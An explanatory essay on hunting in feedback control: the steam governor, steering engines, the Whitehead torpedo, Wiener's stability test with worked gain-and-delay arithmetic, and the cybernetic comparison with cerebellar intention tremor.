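# Hunting, oscillation and purpose tremor: how early cybernetics explained failed goal pursuit

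## What is hunting, and where was it known before cybernetics?

Hunting is an unwanted oscillation in a machine that controls itself. A machine built to hold a set speed, position or temperature overshoots the set value, corrects, overshoots in the other direction, and keeps repeating the cycle. Engineers already had a name for this problem in the nineteenth century. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow connected it with a tremor seen in some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When these patients reach for a pencil, the hand swings back and forth past it. Neurologists call this intention tremor, and Wiener called it purpose tremor. The three men explained both the machine's oscillation and the patient's as the result of faulty feedback.

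Their comparison helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took its name from Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). It also offered an odd account of failure, in which a hunting machine can have the right goal, measure its error accurately and have ample power to correct it, yet never settle at the goal. The larger question is whether this account explains how goal-seeking systems fail in general or only one way they fail.

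### The parts of a feedback loop

A house has an oil burner and a thermostat set to 20 degrees. On a cold morning, the thermometer in the hall reads 17. The goal is 20, the measurement is 17, and the error is the three-degree difference. As a correction, the thermostat increases the flow of oil to the burner. The effect is a warmer hall, which changes the thermometer reading and so changes the error. Engineers call this a loop because the chain of causes runs in a circle.

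Error here means the difference as the system measures it. If the builder hangs the thermometer over a radiator, it may read 20 while the rest of the hall is at 17. The thermostat then has no error to act on, and the hall stays cold even though every part of the loop works.

A thermostat differs from a burner on a timer because it has a return path from the effect back to the measurement. Wiener illustrated the point with a railway signal tower. The signalman pulls levers to move distant switches and signals, but he cannot assume that they have moved, because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm. So each switch and signal has a telltale in the tower that shows him its actual state, and he acts on that. Unlike the thermostat's loop, this one needs a person to complete it.

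Both are cases of negative feedback, in which the difference between the goal and the present state drives action that reduces that difference. "Negative" means that the feedback opposes the departure from the goal, not that it is bad. Positive feedback increases the departure. If an electrician wired the thermostat backwards, so that the burner ran harder as the hall got hotter, the feedback would be positive, and the temperature would climb until the burner could give no more.

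Gain and delay help describe how a loop behaves over time. Gain is how strongly the system responds to a given error. Many household thermostats only switch the burner on or off, but gain is easier to understand with a thermostat that can open the oil valve by different amounts. The further it opens the valve for each degree of error, the higher its gain. Delay is the time between an error arising and the correction taking effect. The burner must heat the water, the water must reach the radiators, and the radiators must warm the air. When the thermometer reads 20 and the thermostat has cut back the oil, the radiators are still full of hot water, and the hall may go on to 22. Then the radiators cool, the hall drops below 20, and the heat again arrives late.

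Whether the temperature settles depends partly on damping, which is whatever weakens an oscillation so that it dies away. The walls of the house provide some damping, because heat leaks through them faster as the rooms get warmer, which reduces the overshoot. In a well-designed system, the temperature settles after a swing or two. Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat can send the temperature of a house into violent oscillations, which he compared to the movements of the cerebellar patient.

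### Hunting, and where the word came from

Engineers say a controlled machine is hunting when it keeps swinging around its target instead of settling on it. The machine is often a servomechanism, which uses negative feedback to bring a position or motion to a commanded value. The physicist Alejandro Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, classes hunting as a self-oscillation, a vibration that draws on a steady source of power and sets its own rhythm. In an oil-heated house, the tank provides a constant supply of oil, and the timing of the control loop turns that supply into a regular rise and fall in temperature. A child on a playground swing is not self-oscillating when a parent pushes in time, because the rhythm comes from the parent.

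Engineers began using the word "hunting" in the nineteenth century for machines that seemed to hunt for their equilibrium. The steam engine governor shows why the word fit. The goal of James Watt's governor is to keep the engine at a steady speed whatever its load. Two balls hang from rods on opposite sides of a rotating shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise, and a linkage closes the steam valves. When the engine slows, the balls fall and the linkage opens the valves.

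No governor can hold the speed exactly constant, because the speed has to change before the balls can move. Builders could make a governor sensitive enough to keep an engine within 1 per cent of its normal speed. They had reason not to if the load changed suddenly and the engine had a light flywheel, because such a sensitive governor was liable to hunt. *All About Engines*, a book from the age of the reciprocating steam engine, explains that a sensitive governor, once disturbed, oscillates as if it were "hunting" for variations in the engine that "do not really occur". The load may have stopped changing, while the governor keeps responding to swings in speed caused by its own valve movements.

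The same book describes a remedy, the dash-pot. A rod attached to the governor's operating gear ends in a piston that moves in a small cylinder. The piston resists quick movement much more than slow movement, so the governor can still follow a real change of load while the dash-pot absorbs the energy of its swinging, an effect called damping. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed such machines mathematically in 1868, distinguishing disturbances that grow or die away steadily from oscillations that grow or die away.

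By the early twentieth century the word had spread beyond steam engines. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913), under *Hunt*, applies it to a governor whose balls move a long way for a small change of load, an arc-lamp clutch that moves rapidly up and down as the current varies, and a pair of alternators that seesaw when they run in parallel. The editors called the motion a "forced oscillation", a term physicists now reserve for vibrations driven by an outside periodic force. Merriam-Webster's modern entry for *hunting* uses "self-induced" instead, which is more accurate. Engineers could recognise hunting, and often cure it, before they had precise general terms for its cause.

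Railwaymen also used the word "hunting" for the side-to-side swaying of train wheels. The wheels are slightly conical and sit in pairs on a rigid axle. If a pair drifts left, the left wheel rolls on a wider part of its cone than the right wheel does, and the axle steers back towards the middle of the track. But it reaches the middle at an angle, crosses it, and drifts right until the cones turn it again. Below a critical speed the swaying dies out, but above that speed it grows until the wheel flanges strike the rails. This case stretches the definition of hunting, because the wheels' shape alone returns them to the centre, without a dial or measuring instrument. So hunting does not require a goal that anyone has written into a controller, though the cases that interested Wiener all had one.

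### The steering engine

A large steamship's rudder was too heavy for one helmsman. The largest ships might need as many as a hundred men to work the steering gear, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history. In 1866 the engineer John McFarlane Gray patented a steam steering engine with feedback, and the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of its day, was the first to use it. One person could then turn a light wheel while steam moved the rudder to match.

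Wiener chose a machine of this kind as his first example of feedback. When the helmsman turns the wheel, a linkage compares its angle with that of the tiller, the lever that turns the rudder, and holds a steam valve open while the two differ. Steam pushes the tiller towards the angle set by the wheel. The tiller's movement gradually closes the valve, and the rudder stops when the angles agree. In the terms of the thermostat, the wheel's angle is the goal, the tiller's angle is the measurement and the steam is the correction.

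The arrangement has an advantage over admitting a fixed dose of steam for each turn of the wheel. If friction or another force holds the tiller back, the difference between tiller and wheel persists, so the valve admits more steam and the push grows until the tiller moves. The helmsman gets roughly the rudder angle he asked for, whatever the load. Wiener regarded this independence of load as the main benefit of feedback in general.

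The same responsiveness can make the machine fail. Wiener wrote that, given some delay, a feedback that is "too brusque" makes the rudder overshoot. By "too brusque" he meant that the gain is too high for the delay in the loop. The linkage then detects an error on the other side and opens the valve the other way, and the rudder overshoots still more. The swings widen until the steering mechanism "goes into a wild oscillation or hunting, and breaks down completely". This can happen even when the linkage compares the two angles correctly and the valve opens as designed.

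The passage is thin evidence, since Wiener named no ship and gave no measurements. He used the steering engine to explain a phenomenon that he believed engineers understood "very thoroughly from a quantitative point of view", and he referred readers to a 1946 textbook, LeRoy MacColl's *Fundamental Theory of Servomechanisms*, for the details. Later in *Cybernetics* he worked out the conditions under which such a loop becomes unstable, and discussed a gyrocompass steering system that needs two feedbacks to keep it steady. The verbal version has lasted longer outside engineering, and it is easy to read too much into it. The trouble comes from corrections that are both strong and late, not from feedback itself, and a strong correction is not always a brusque one.

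### The torpedo that could not keep its depth

The Whitehead torpedo, a self-propelled underwater weapon designed by the English engineer Robert Whitehead, is a better documented case. It had to run at a set depth, because it would pass under its target if it ran too deep and might break the surface if it ran too shallow. Whitehead first used a hydrostat, a device that senses water pressure, which rises in proportion to depth. The hydrostat moved a pair of horizontal fins that steered the torpedo up when it was too deep and down when it was too shallow.

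This is negative feedback with a sound goal and a sound measurement, yet the torpedo swung above and below its set depth instead of settling. This happened because the fins change the torpedo's pitch, the angle at which its nose points up or down, and the depth then changes as the torpedo runs forward along that slope. If the torpedo starts too deep, the fins tilt its nose up and it climbs. At the set depth the error is zero and the hydrostat levels the fins, but the nose still points upward and the propeller is still driving, so the torpedo keeps climbing. The fins begin to push the nose down only after it has passed the set depth, which is too late to level it off there.

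Whitehead solved the problem by adding a pendulum. The pendulum hangs straight down while the torpedo tilts around it, so the angle between them shows the torpedo's pitch. A linkage combined this angle with the hydrostat's depth reading before moving the fins. When the torpedo climbed steeply towards its set depth, the pendulum's signal opposed the hydrostat's and began to level the nose before the torpedo arrived. Adjusting the linkage changed how strongly each signal affected the fins. Depth errors fell from about 12 metres either way to as little as 15 centimetres. The mechanism became known as "The Secret", and torpedoes used it until the end of the Second World War.

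Like a dash-pot, the pendulum damps oscillation, but a dash-pot does so by resisting motion and draining energy from it. The pendulum supplies information that the depth reading lacks, namely whether the torpedo is pointing up or down and how steeply, so that the fins can damp the swing. Turning down the gain alone would have weakened the torpedo's response to every error, including the ones that mattered. With the pendulum, the torpedo could correct firmly and still stop correcting in time.

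### Gun-laying in the Second World War

Bissell observes in a *history of automatic control* that it was already clear in the nineteenth century that feedback systems tend towards instability. The demand for high-performance gun control later helped turn the scattered remedies into a coherent theory. Anti-aircraft fire was especially hard to control because aeroplanes now flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, so a gun had to point at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Following such a target takes quick, strong corrections to a heavy gun, the kind that start a servomechanism hunting.

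Wiener and Bigelow met oscillation too, while trying to predict the plane's path. The better their early designs fitted a smooth curve, the more easily a small roughness in the track set the apparatus swinging, and the longer it took to settle. The loop also usually included a gun-pointer who followed the target, and the designers needed to describe his behaviour mathematically along with the machine's. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success", but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback. If a gun-pointer's arm works by feedback, it ought to be capable of hunting, so Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether physicians had ever seen an arm do this.

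## How does a correction in the right direction become a growing oscillation?

A gunner's arm, a torpedo and a steering engine can each correct an error only after some delay. Simple arithmetic shows how much this delay matters.

### Gain with and without delay

Take an air conditioner that can both heat and cool, and suppose that it changes the temperature of a room once every ten minutes. The room starts 10 degrees too cold, so the error is 10. At each step the air conditioner removes g times the present error, where g is the gain. That leaves

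new error = (1 − g) × old error

With a gain of 0.5, the error halves at every step, and with a gain of 1, it disappears in one step. With a gain of 1.2, the air conditioner heats the room by 12 degrees when it needs 10. The error runs 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08, where a minus sign means the room is too warm. Every correction overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last, so the temperature settles.

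At a gain of exactly 2, the room swings between 10 degrees too cold and 10 degrees too warm forever. Above 2, the swings grow. A gain of 2.5, for example, gives successive errors of 10, −15 and 22.5 degrees. So this loop settles for any gain between 0 and 2. The same limit determines the largest safe step size in some machine-learning methods. Few designers would build a machine that corrects an error by more than twice its size, so hunting would be rare if this were its only cause.

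Now suppose the thermometer reading reaches the air conditioner one step late, so each correction uses the error from ten minutes earlier. The gain is still 1.2, and the room has been 10 degrees too cold for some time.

| Step | Error now | Error in the late reading | Action | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | heats by 12 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 10 | heats by 12 | −14 |
| 3 | −14 | −2 | cools by 2.4 | −11.6 |
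| 4 | −11.6 | −14 | cools by 16.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 5.2 | −11.6 | cools by 13.9 | 19.1 |

At step 2 the room is already too warm, but the air conditioner heats it by another 12 degrees because it is using a reading taken when the room was cold. At step 5 it cools a room that is already too cold. Each action is in the right direction for the reading, but in two of the five steps the reading shows the room as too cold when it is too warm, or the reverse.

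The next error is e(n) − g·e(n−1), where e(n) is the error now, e(n−1) is the error one step ago and g is the gain. If the error changes by a constant factor r at each step, then r² − r + g = 0. When g is above 1/4, the solutions for r are complex numbers, so the error oscillates. Both solutions have size √g, so the swings shrink if g is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At a gain of 1.2, they grow by about 10 per cent a step, or nearly 70 per cent over a full cycle. One step of delay cuts the highest usable gain from 2 to 1, and a second step would cut it to about 0.62.

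Many controllers act continuously instead of in steps. For these the corresponding equation is

rate of change of error = −k × (error a time T ago)

Here T is the delay and k is the gain, now measured as the fraction of the error that the controller removes per unit of time. The system's behavior depends on the product kT. Up to 1/e, or about 0.37, the error fades without oscillating. Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the system swings past the goal, but the swings die away. At exactly π/2 the swings keep a constant size, and one full cycle takes 4T. Above π/2 the swings grow.

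With a delay of ten minutes, the temperature starts to swing once the air conditioner corrects more than about 3.7 per cent of the error per minute. The swings grow once it corrects more than about 15.7 per cent per minute, and at that limit the temperature goes through a full cycle every 40 minutes. Halving the delay doubles both limits, so a designer who wants a stable loop can make it respond less strongly or sooner.

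Atay (1997), in *Stability, Feedback, and Delays*, observes that engineers can neglect such delays in most problems without much error, but that biological and physiological systems are different. The systematic mathematical study of delayed systems began only in 1942, with the engineer Nicolas Minorsky, but Jenkins traces the basic idea to the astronomer George Biddell Airy's 1830 paper on the human voice.

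Airy wanted to know how a steady stream of air keeps the vocal cords vibrating despite friction. He supposed that part of the force pulling a cord back to its resting position depends on where the cord was a moment earlier. As the cord swings through the resting position, that part of the force has not yet changed direction, so it pushes the cord onward and gives it energy. Larger swings produce a larger push, so the swings grow exponentially. For short delays the effect is the same as damping with its sign reversed, which physicists call negative damping.

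### "Positive for certain frequencies"

This arithmetic explains a remark in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the paper that first set out the cyberneticians' comparison. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wrote that continuous feedback can lead to clumsy behaviour if it is poorly damped and so becomes "positive instead of negative for certain frequencies of oscillation". The machine's wiring has not changed, and the correction still opposes the measured error, so how can the feedback change sign at one frequency and not at another?

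A fixed delay takes up a larger share of a fast swing than of a slow one. If the room drifts from cold to warm and back over a whole day, a reading ten minutes old is nearly correct, and the air conditioner opposes the drift. If the room swings once every 40 minutes, the same delay is a quarter of the cycle, so the heating is strongest a quarter of a cycle after the room was coldest. The heat also takes time to build up, which delays its effect on the temperature by another quarter of a cycle. The heat therefore has its greatest effect half a cycle after the room was coldest, just when the room is warmest, so the feedback at that frequency is positive.

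"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a machine that steers towards a moving light. If the machine seriously overshoots when the light moves, it receives a stronger stimulus to turn the other way. If it overshoots again, the swings widen until it misses the light. The paper then compares the machine with a cerebellar patient carrying a glass of water. The example conveys the pattern but includes no delay or measure of gain, so a reader cannot tell which machines would behave this way and which would settle.

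The remark also conflates two conditions for growth. The returning signal must be late enough to reinforce the swing and strong enough to maintain it. A loop with positive feedback at some frequency can still be stable if the signal comes back weaker. In the room example, the feedback on a swing of 40 minutes is positive at every gain, but below the gain limit each trip around the loop returns only part of the swing, so it fades.

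Telephone engineers already knew that strong feedback does not by itself cause oscillation. In *Regeneration Theory* (1932), Harry Nyquist noted that some amplifiers remained stable even though the signal returning around the loop was about 100 times the original, because it returned with the opposite sign.

### The stability test in *Cybernetics*

Chapter IV of *Cybernetics* turns this into a general test. In its standard loop, a motor receives the difference between the input and a fraction or multiple of its own output. If A stands for what the motor does to its input, and λ for the number that multiplies the output on its way back, then

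output = input × A / (1 + λA)

The formula quantifies the steering engine's independence of load. If A is a plain number, 10, and λ is 1, the output is 10/11 of the input, or about 0.91. If a heavy load halves the motor's strength to 5, the output falls only to 0.83, a loss of about 8 per cent. With λ at 10, the same load reduces the output by about 1 per cent, which gives engineers a good reason to raise the gain. A textbook chapter, *The Dynamics of Feedback Systems*, states the general rule that when the feedback is large, the behaviour of the whole system depends almost entirely on the return path and hardly at all on the motor.

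A real motor's response, A, depends on frequency. If the motor's input rises and falls as a smooth wave, its output is a wave of the same frequency but a different size, and usually a later one. A therefore describes both the change in size and the delay at each frequency. If A equals −1/λ at some frequency, 1 + λA is zero and the formula breaks down. At that frequency the motor returns the wave half a cycle late, and therefore upside down, at 1/λ of its original size. Multiplying by λ restores its size, and the subtraction turns it the right way up. The wave now supplies its own input, so the machine can go on oscillating without any command to move.

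To apply the test, an engineer plots A as a curve on a sheet. Each frequency gives one point, whose distance from the centre shows how large the output wave is and whose direction shows how late it is. The engineer also marks the point −1/λ, which lies to the left of the centre. If the mark falls inside the curve, the system goes into what Wiener called "unrestrained and increasing oscillation". If it falls outside, the loop is stable. If it falls on the curve itself, the system will usually oscillate, but the oscillation won't grow. For curves that cross themselves, Wiener defined "inside" by the direction in which the curve runs. Raising the gain moves the mark towards the centre, where the curve is more likely to surround it.

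An engineer can measure the curve with the loop disconnected, and so learn whether the machine will hunt before closing the loop. However, LibreTexts' *The Stability Problem* defines a stable system as one whose output stays within bounds whenever its input does, so even a machine that swings twenty times before settling counts as stable.

### One lag, two lags, three lags

Wiener tried the test on several simple machines, most of which have a lag rather than the pure delay of the earlier examples. After a pure delay the whole response arrives at once, while a lagged response begins immediately but takes time to build up. For example, when a cold thermometer is put into hot water, its reading climbs quickly and then more slowly. The constant k now stands for the length of the lag, which is the time the reading takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to its final value.

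| Machine | Curve | Highest stable gain |
|---|---|---|
| One lag | A circle lying to the right of the centre | No limit |
| Two equal lags in a row | A heart-shaped curve that reaches the left-hand axis only at the centre | No limit |
| Three equal lags in a row | A looped curve that crosses the left-hand axis at −1/8 | 8 |
| Pure delay | A circle of radius 1 around the centre | 1 |

A single lag can delay a wave by at most a quarter of a cycle, and it comes close to that only for very rapid waves, which it also shrinks almost to nothing. Two lags therefore can't fully reverse a wave without nearly eliminating it, but three can. If the three lags are equal, there is one frequency at which each delays the wave by a sixth of a cycle, for a total of half a cycle. Each lag also halves the wave at that frequency, so it emerges at one eighth of its original size. A gain of 8 exactly offsets this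 loss, and any higher gain makes the wave grow.

The second edition of *Cybernetics* gives a different figure, ruling out feedback with a coefficient "exceeding 1/8". This must be a slip. Wiener's equation for the curve puts the crossing at −1/8, and his test compares that point with −1/λ, so the limiting value of λ is 8. The printed figure is the position of the crossing, without its minus sign, rather than the gain. Anyone who used it would limit the gain to one sixty-fourth of the true maximum. Wiener admitted in the preface that the first edition contained typographical errors and a few errors of content, and this one seems to have survived his corrections.

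"No limit" also needs qualifying. A system with two equal lags and a gain of 100 passes the stability test, but each full swing is still about 53 per cent as large as the one before, and a higher gain brings that fraction closer to 100 per cent. The oscillation always dies away, but it may still be unpleasant for a ship's passengers. No real machine has exactly two lags, either. The valve, the linkage and the measuring instrument each add a small one, and a third lag, however short, brings back a limit on the gain.

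The pure delay has the lowest gain limit of the four because it returns every wave at full size. For any delay, a wave whose cycle lasts twice as long comes back exactly half a cycle late, and a gain of 1 is enough to keep it going. The continuous air conditioner had a different limit, π/2, and a longer cycle, 4T, because its corrections had to build up over time.

The test gives the frequency of the oscillation as well as the gain at which it begins. The frequency of what Wiener called "incipient oscillation" is the one at the point where the curve's boundary lies furthest to the left on the axis. For three equal lags of one second each, a full cycle takes about 3.6 seconds. This prediction allows the explanation to be checked. If a machine with known lags oscillates at a quite different frequency from the one predicted, the loop in question is probably not the cause.

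A single feedback loop around three lags is stable only up to a limited gain. If an engineer gives each lag its own loop, each loop contains only one lag and can, in theory, stay stable at any gain. Each loop also speeds up the lag it encloses. For example, a gain of 9 around a ten-second lag shortens it to one second, but also reduces the output, which the engineer must amplify again. Wiener noted that three loops, or even two, could do for a chain of three lags what a single loop could not.

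### The ship that needs two feedbacks

The gyrocompass example shows the same principle when no choice of gain would help. Wiener took it from MacColl's *Fundamental theory of servomechanisms* (1945). A quartermaster sets a course, a gyrocompass shows the ship's actual heading, and the angle between them is the error. In the simplest design, the error directly opens the valves of the steering engine, so the rudder turns faster when the error is larger.

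The correction overshoots because the error controls the rudder's speed rather than its angle. While the ship is to the left of its course, the engine keeps turning the rudder further to the right. When the ship returns to its course, the error is zero and the rudder stops moving, but it is then at its greatest angle and keeps turning the ship. The engine starts to bring the rudder back only after the ship has crossed to the other side.

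Three stages separate the error from its correction. The error sets how fast the rudder's angle changes, the angle sets how fast the ship's rate of turn changes, and the rate of turn sets how fast the heading changes. If friction is negligible, the result is

third derivative of the error = −c × error

where c combines the gain with the properties of the ship. (A third derivative is a rate of change taken three times over, as acceleration is a rate of change taken twice.) The solution is an oscillation in which each full swing is about 38 times the last. That factor does not depend on c. Turning down the gain makes the swings slower, but they still grow 38-fold from one to the next. Wiener's conclusion was that "no servomechanism whatever will stabilize the system". He then added some friction, which resists the ship's turning, and found that the loop was still unstable at every gain.

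If the error instead sets the rudder's angle, the rudder is straight whenever the ship is on course, and friction takes energy out of each swing. In this simplified model, the loop is stable at any gain.

The designer gets that behaviour from the same steering engine by adding a second feedback loop. An instrument measures the rudder's angle, and the valves respond to the difference between the course error and that angle. This inner loop works like McFarlane Gray's steering engine, with the compass error replacing the helmsman's wheel. Wiener described this two-loop arrangement as the usual one for steering ships by gyrocompass.

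The inner loop works only if its own gain is high enough, or in his words "if we open the valves wide enough". If the inner loop is sluggish, the rudder again arrives late and the ship hunts. Turning the gain down, the common advice for curing hunting, would therefore be wrong for this part of the machine. But even a very fast inner loop cannot supply the damping, so without friction the ship would swing from side to side at a constant size. The second feedback gets the rudder back in time, and the friction then damps the swing.

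Wiener also argued that a single feedback could not steady a system as complex as a hand, with its many joints, so the voluntary control of a movement must have other feedbacks to support it. The example of the ship makes this plausible but does not prove it, because the number of joints alone does not determine how many feedback loops a limb needs.

### Why the swings stop growing

All these calculations assume that the machine is linear, meaning that doubling the input always doubles the output, however large the input is. An unstable oscillation in a linear machine would grow without end, but in a real machine it eventually stops growing because valves open only so far, rudders reach their stops and amplifiers reach their maximum output.

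Suppose that the air conditioner in the room with the late thermometer can change the temperature by at most 12 degrees in a step, with the gain still at 1.2 and the delay at one step. The error is then 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 0.4, 12.4, and within a few more steps it settles into a repeating cycle of 12, 12, 0, −12, −12, 0. A room that starts only 1 degree too cold takes longer to reach the same cycle, because the size of the swing depends on the air conditioner's limit rather than the size of the first error.

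Wiener used an organ pipe to explain why a growing oscillation stops growing. The linear theory of the pipe gives the pitch of the note but not its loudness. A better theory includes the stream of air across the lip of the pipe. At certain air speeds, the slightest disturbance starts a vibration that draws energy from the stream, and the vibration grows until the pipe loses energy as fast as it gains it. Wiener described a similar balance in an amplifier whose gain drops as the average size of its input rises. A growing oscillation there weakens the feedback that maintains it until the two come into balance. He thought that some tremors in the body might work roughly like this.

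The rhythm of other oscillations does not come from any nearly linear part of the system. In an example of the kind that the physicist Balthasar van der Pol studied, gas flows into a chamber where a pilot light is burning. The gas builds up until the mixture can explode, the explosion uses up the gas, and the process begins again. The interval between explosions depends on how fast gas and air enter, how fast the products of burning escape, and what mixture will explode. The stability test would be a poor guide to the rhythm of such a system.

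Even when these limits stop the oscillation from growing, the machine still fails to hold its goal. The room in the example above never stays at the right temperature, although the error never exceeds 14 degrees. A limit may also come too late, as with the steering engine that oscillates until it breaks. Because of non-linearity, the linear test applies only to small swings around the goal and cannot give the size of the large ones that follow. In the second edition, published in 1961, Wiener wrote that the simple linear feedbacks of his first edition had turned out to be "far less simple and far less linear" than they had seemed.

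### Remedies

Besides the steering engine's second feedback, the chapter's remedies include a compensator, which adjusts the command before it reaches the motor to offset the motor's known faults. If a motor always starts slowly, for instance, the compensator gives it an extra push at the start. A compensator without feedback cannot hunt because it has no loop, but it suits the motor only as long as the motor stays the same. Feedback handles a change of load or a worn part much better. Wiener called the two methods competitors and saw reasons to combine them.

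The effect depends on where the designer puts the compensator. A compensator outside the loop doesn't change the limit on the gain, and it has to suit the average behaviour of the whole feedback system. One inside the loop changes the limit, though Wiener doubted that it could ordinarily raise it very much. He was confident that it would improve performance at the same gain.

He seems to have been too cautious. In his example of three lags, a compensator that responds to both the error and its rate of change can, in theory, cancel one lag exactly. That leaves two lags, for which the test sets no limit on the gain. Whitehead's pendulum did a similar job for the torpedo. In practice the cancellation is never exact, and a device that responds to rapid change also responds to small jitters in the measurement, so the gain still has a limit, though it may be much higher.

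Engineers had been using the rate of change for some time. Bissell recounts that Minorsky's analysis of ship steering in the 1920s clarified how three-term control works. A three-term controller responds to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID controller*, describes two industrial controllers, the Fulscope and the Stabilog, that offered the rate-of-change term under the trade names Pre-act and Hyper-reset. Users could adjust the Fulscope fully on site, but they had no established method for choosing the settings, and a badly set remedy for hunting can itself cause hunting.

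Wiener called feedback anticipatory when the compensator in the loop predicts. A duck hunter, like an anti-aircraft gunner, measures his error from where the target will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already distinguished predictive feedback from the simpler kind, with the example of a cat that runs towards where a mouse is going instead of where it is.

Prediction can also make up for delay within the loop. At the second step in the table, the late reading gives an error of 10 although the room is already 2 degrees too warm. If the air conditioner keeps a record of its last action, which was to heat the room by 12 degrees, it can subtract 12 from the late reading to get −2, the true present error, and cool the room by 2.4 degrees. Continuing in this way, it produces the errors 10, −2, 0.4, the same sequence as with no delay. But this works only if the last action had its full expected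 effect. If someone has opened a window, the record is wrong, and the air conditioner cannot correct for this until the next reading arrives. Wiener gave no general conditions for anticipatory feedback to be stable, and said that the question needed a more thorough discussion than anyone had given it.

Wiener's last remedy deals with machines whose behaviour changes. A driver on an icy road can test how slippery it is by giving the steering wheel a series of small, quick turns, large enough to feel how the car responds but too slight to cause a serious skid, and then steer accordingly. Wiener called this control by informative feedback and sketched a machine that would do the same. The machine adds a weak, rapid vibration to its normal commands, and a filter picks out that vibration in the output. From the size and timing of the returning vibration, the machine determines how its motor is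 behaving under the present load and adjusts its compensator to match.

Wiener suggested a gun turret as a suitable case. The friction in a turret depends on the stiffness of its grease, which depends on the temperature. Neither changes much during a few swings of the gun, so the machine has time to measure the friction and adapt to it. He wrote that the system has no tendency to oscillate if the load changes slowly and the measurement is accurate. The method would fail if the load changed as quickly as the commands, because each adjustment would suit a condition that had already passed, as with the late thermometer. The method also requires the machine's response to small, rapid movements to be a good guide to its response to large, slow ones, but a tyre that grips during a few twitches of the wheel may still slide on a long bend.

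## What did Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow claim about the cerebellar patient?

The stability test applies to a human arm only if the arm works by feedback. Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow thought a tremor seen in some neurological patients showed that it does. By then neurologists had known about the tremor for more than seventy years and had their own explanations.

### What neurologists knew by 1940

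Jean-Martin Charcot described intention tremor in an 1868 lecture on multiple sclerosis, according to *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* (Kakei, Manto and colleagues, 2021). A common test is to ask the patient to touch the tip of his nose. In *Dyssynergia Cerebellaris Myoclonica* (1921), Hunt described a 19-year-old woman whose finger shook harder as it came near her nose and then jerked away. She also had epilepsy and sudden muscular jerks, but her sense of touch and of where her limbs were seemed normal. In an earlier group of Hunt's patients, the shaking stopped entirely when the muscles relaxed.

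Some of the fullest descriptions came from Gordon Holmes, an Irish neurologist who served with the British army in France during the First World War. Roe (2025), in *Gordon Holmes and the Irish spirit of adventure*, explains why the war helped his research. Holmes had already helped to study 40 patients with cerebellar tumours, but a tumour also presses on neighbouring parts of the brain, so a doctor cannot be sure which signs come from the cerebellum. British helmets sat high and left the back of the head exposed. A bullet or shell fragment could injure the cerebellum alone, and the soldier often survived.

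Holmes lectured on cerebellar disease in 1922, and Kakei and colleagues quote him at length. When his patients reached for a target, the finger might sway at the start or move in jerks, especially if they moved slowly. Some overshot, brought the finger back too far, and swayed about the target until they touched it, and only these patients resemble a hunting machine. Others stopped short and covered the remaining distance in irregular jerks. The swaying could continue even with the finger resting on the nose.

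Holmes also noted that in slow movements the rate of the shaking was "irregular or discontinuous". He thought it came mainly from muscles contracting at an uneven rate, and partly from errors in the range and direction of the movement, which the patient then had to correct. So a leading neurologist had included correction as a secondary part of his explanation twenty years before cybernetics.

Holmes also knew other kinds of shaking. In *On Certain Tremors in Organic Cerebral Lesions* (1904), he described nine patients whose symptoms pointed to damage in the midbrain, which lies above the cerebellum and receives much of its output. In one of them, a woman of 59, the left arm shook steadily two and a half to three times a second unless she was asleep or something supported the arm's whole weight. When she moved the arm deliberately, wide, irregular swings of the intention type also disturbed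 the movement.

Nobody had settled the cause of intention tremor. *Progress in Neurology* (1902), a survey of recent medical work, lists two rival views. David Ferrier blamed damage to the superior cerebellar peduncle, a bundle of fibres leaving the cerebellum, because injuring it in monkeys produced a similar tremor. Sharkey blamed pressure on the pyramidal tract, which carries movement commands from the brain to the spinal cord. Hunt later described the tremor as an extreme form of disturbed muscle tone and coordination.

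### The question to Rosenblueth

Wiener and Rosenblueth knew each other from monthly dinners at Harvard Medical School, where someone read a paper on scientific method and the others criticised it. Wiener and Bigelow brought Rosenblueth a hypothesis about voluntary movement. A person decides to pick up a pencil but does not decide which muscles to contract, and usually does not know which they are. The nervous system then reduces the amount by which the pencil is "not yet picked up", and for this it needs continual information about that amount from the eyes or from the limbs themselves.

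Physicians knew of patients who moved badly because they had lost sensory feedback from their limbs. Wiener reasoned that excessive feedback would probably be as serious a handicap as defective feedback. So he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was any disease that made patients overshoot and oscillate uncontrollably when they tried to do something like pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately answered that there was a well-known one called purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum.

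Wiener called this a "most significant confirmation" of the hypothesis, at least for some voluntary activity. He concluded from it that some of the most characteristic activities of the central nervous system run in a circle, out through the muscles and back in through the senses. Physiologists had treated the system as an organ that takes in signals from the senses and sends commands to the muscles.

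The story comes from Wiener, who published it in 1948, at least five years after the conversation. The 1943 paper, which all three men signed, does not mention the question. The order of events matters because a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory was framed without that fact in mind.

### The glass of water

In two paragraphs of their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared a machine that overshoots a moving light with a cerebellar patient. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when an examiner asks him to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. The three men found the analogy "so vivid" that they ventured to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

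The likeness is a reason to suspect that the patient's feedback is poorly damped. The proposal about the cerebellum also assumes that an organ exists to prevent the fault that appears when it is damaged. That assumption is risky. A light flywheel can leave a steam engine's governor hunting, but no engineer would conclude that the flywheel's main function is to control the governor.

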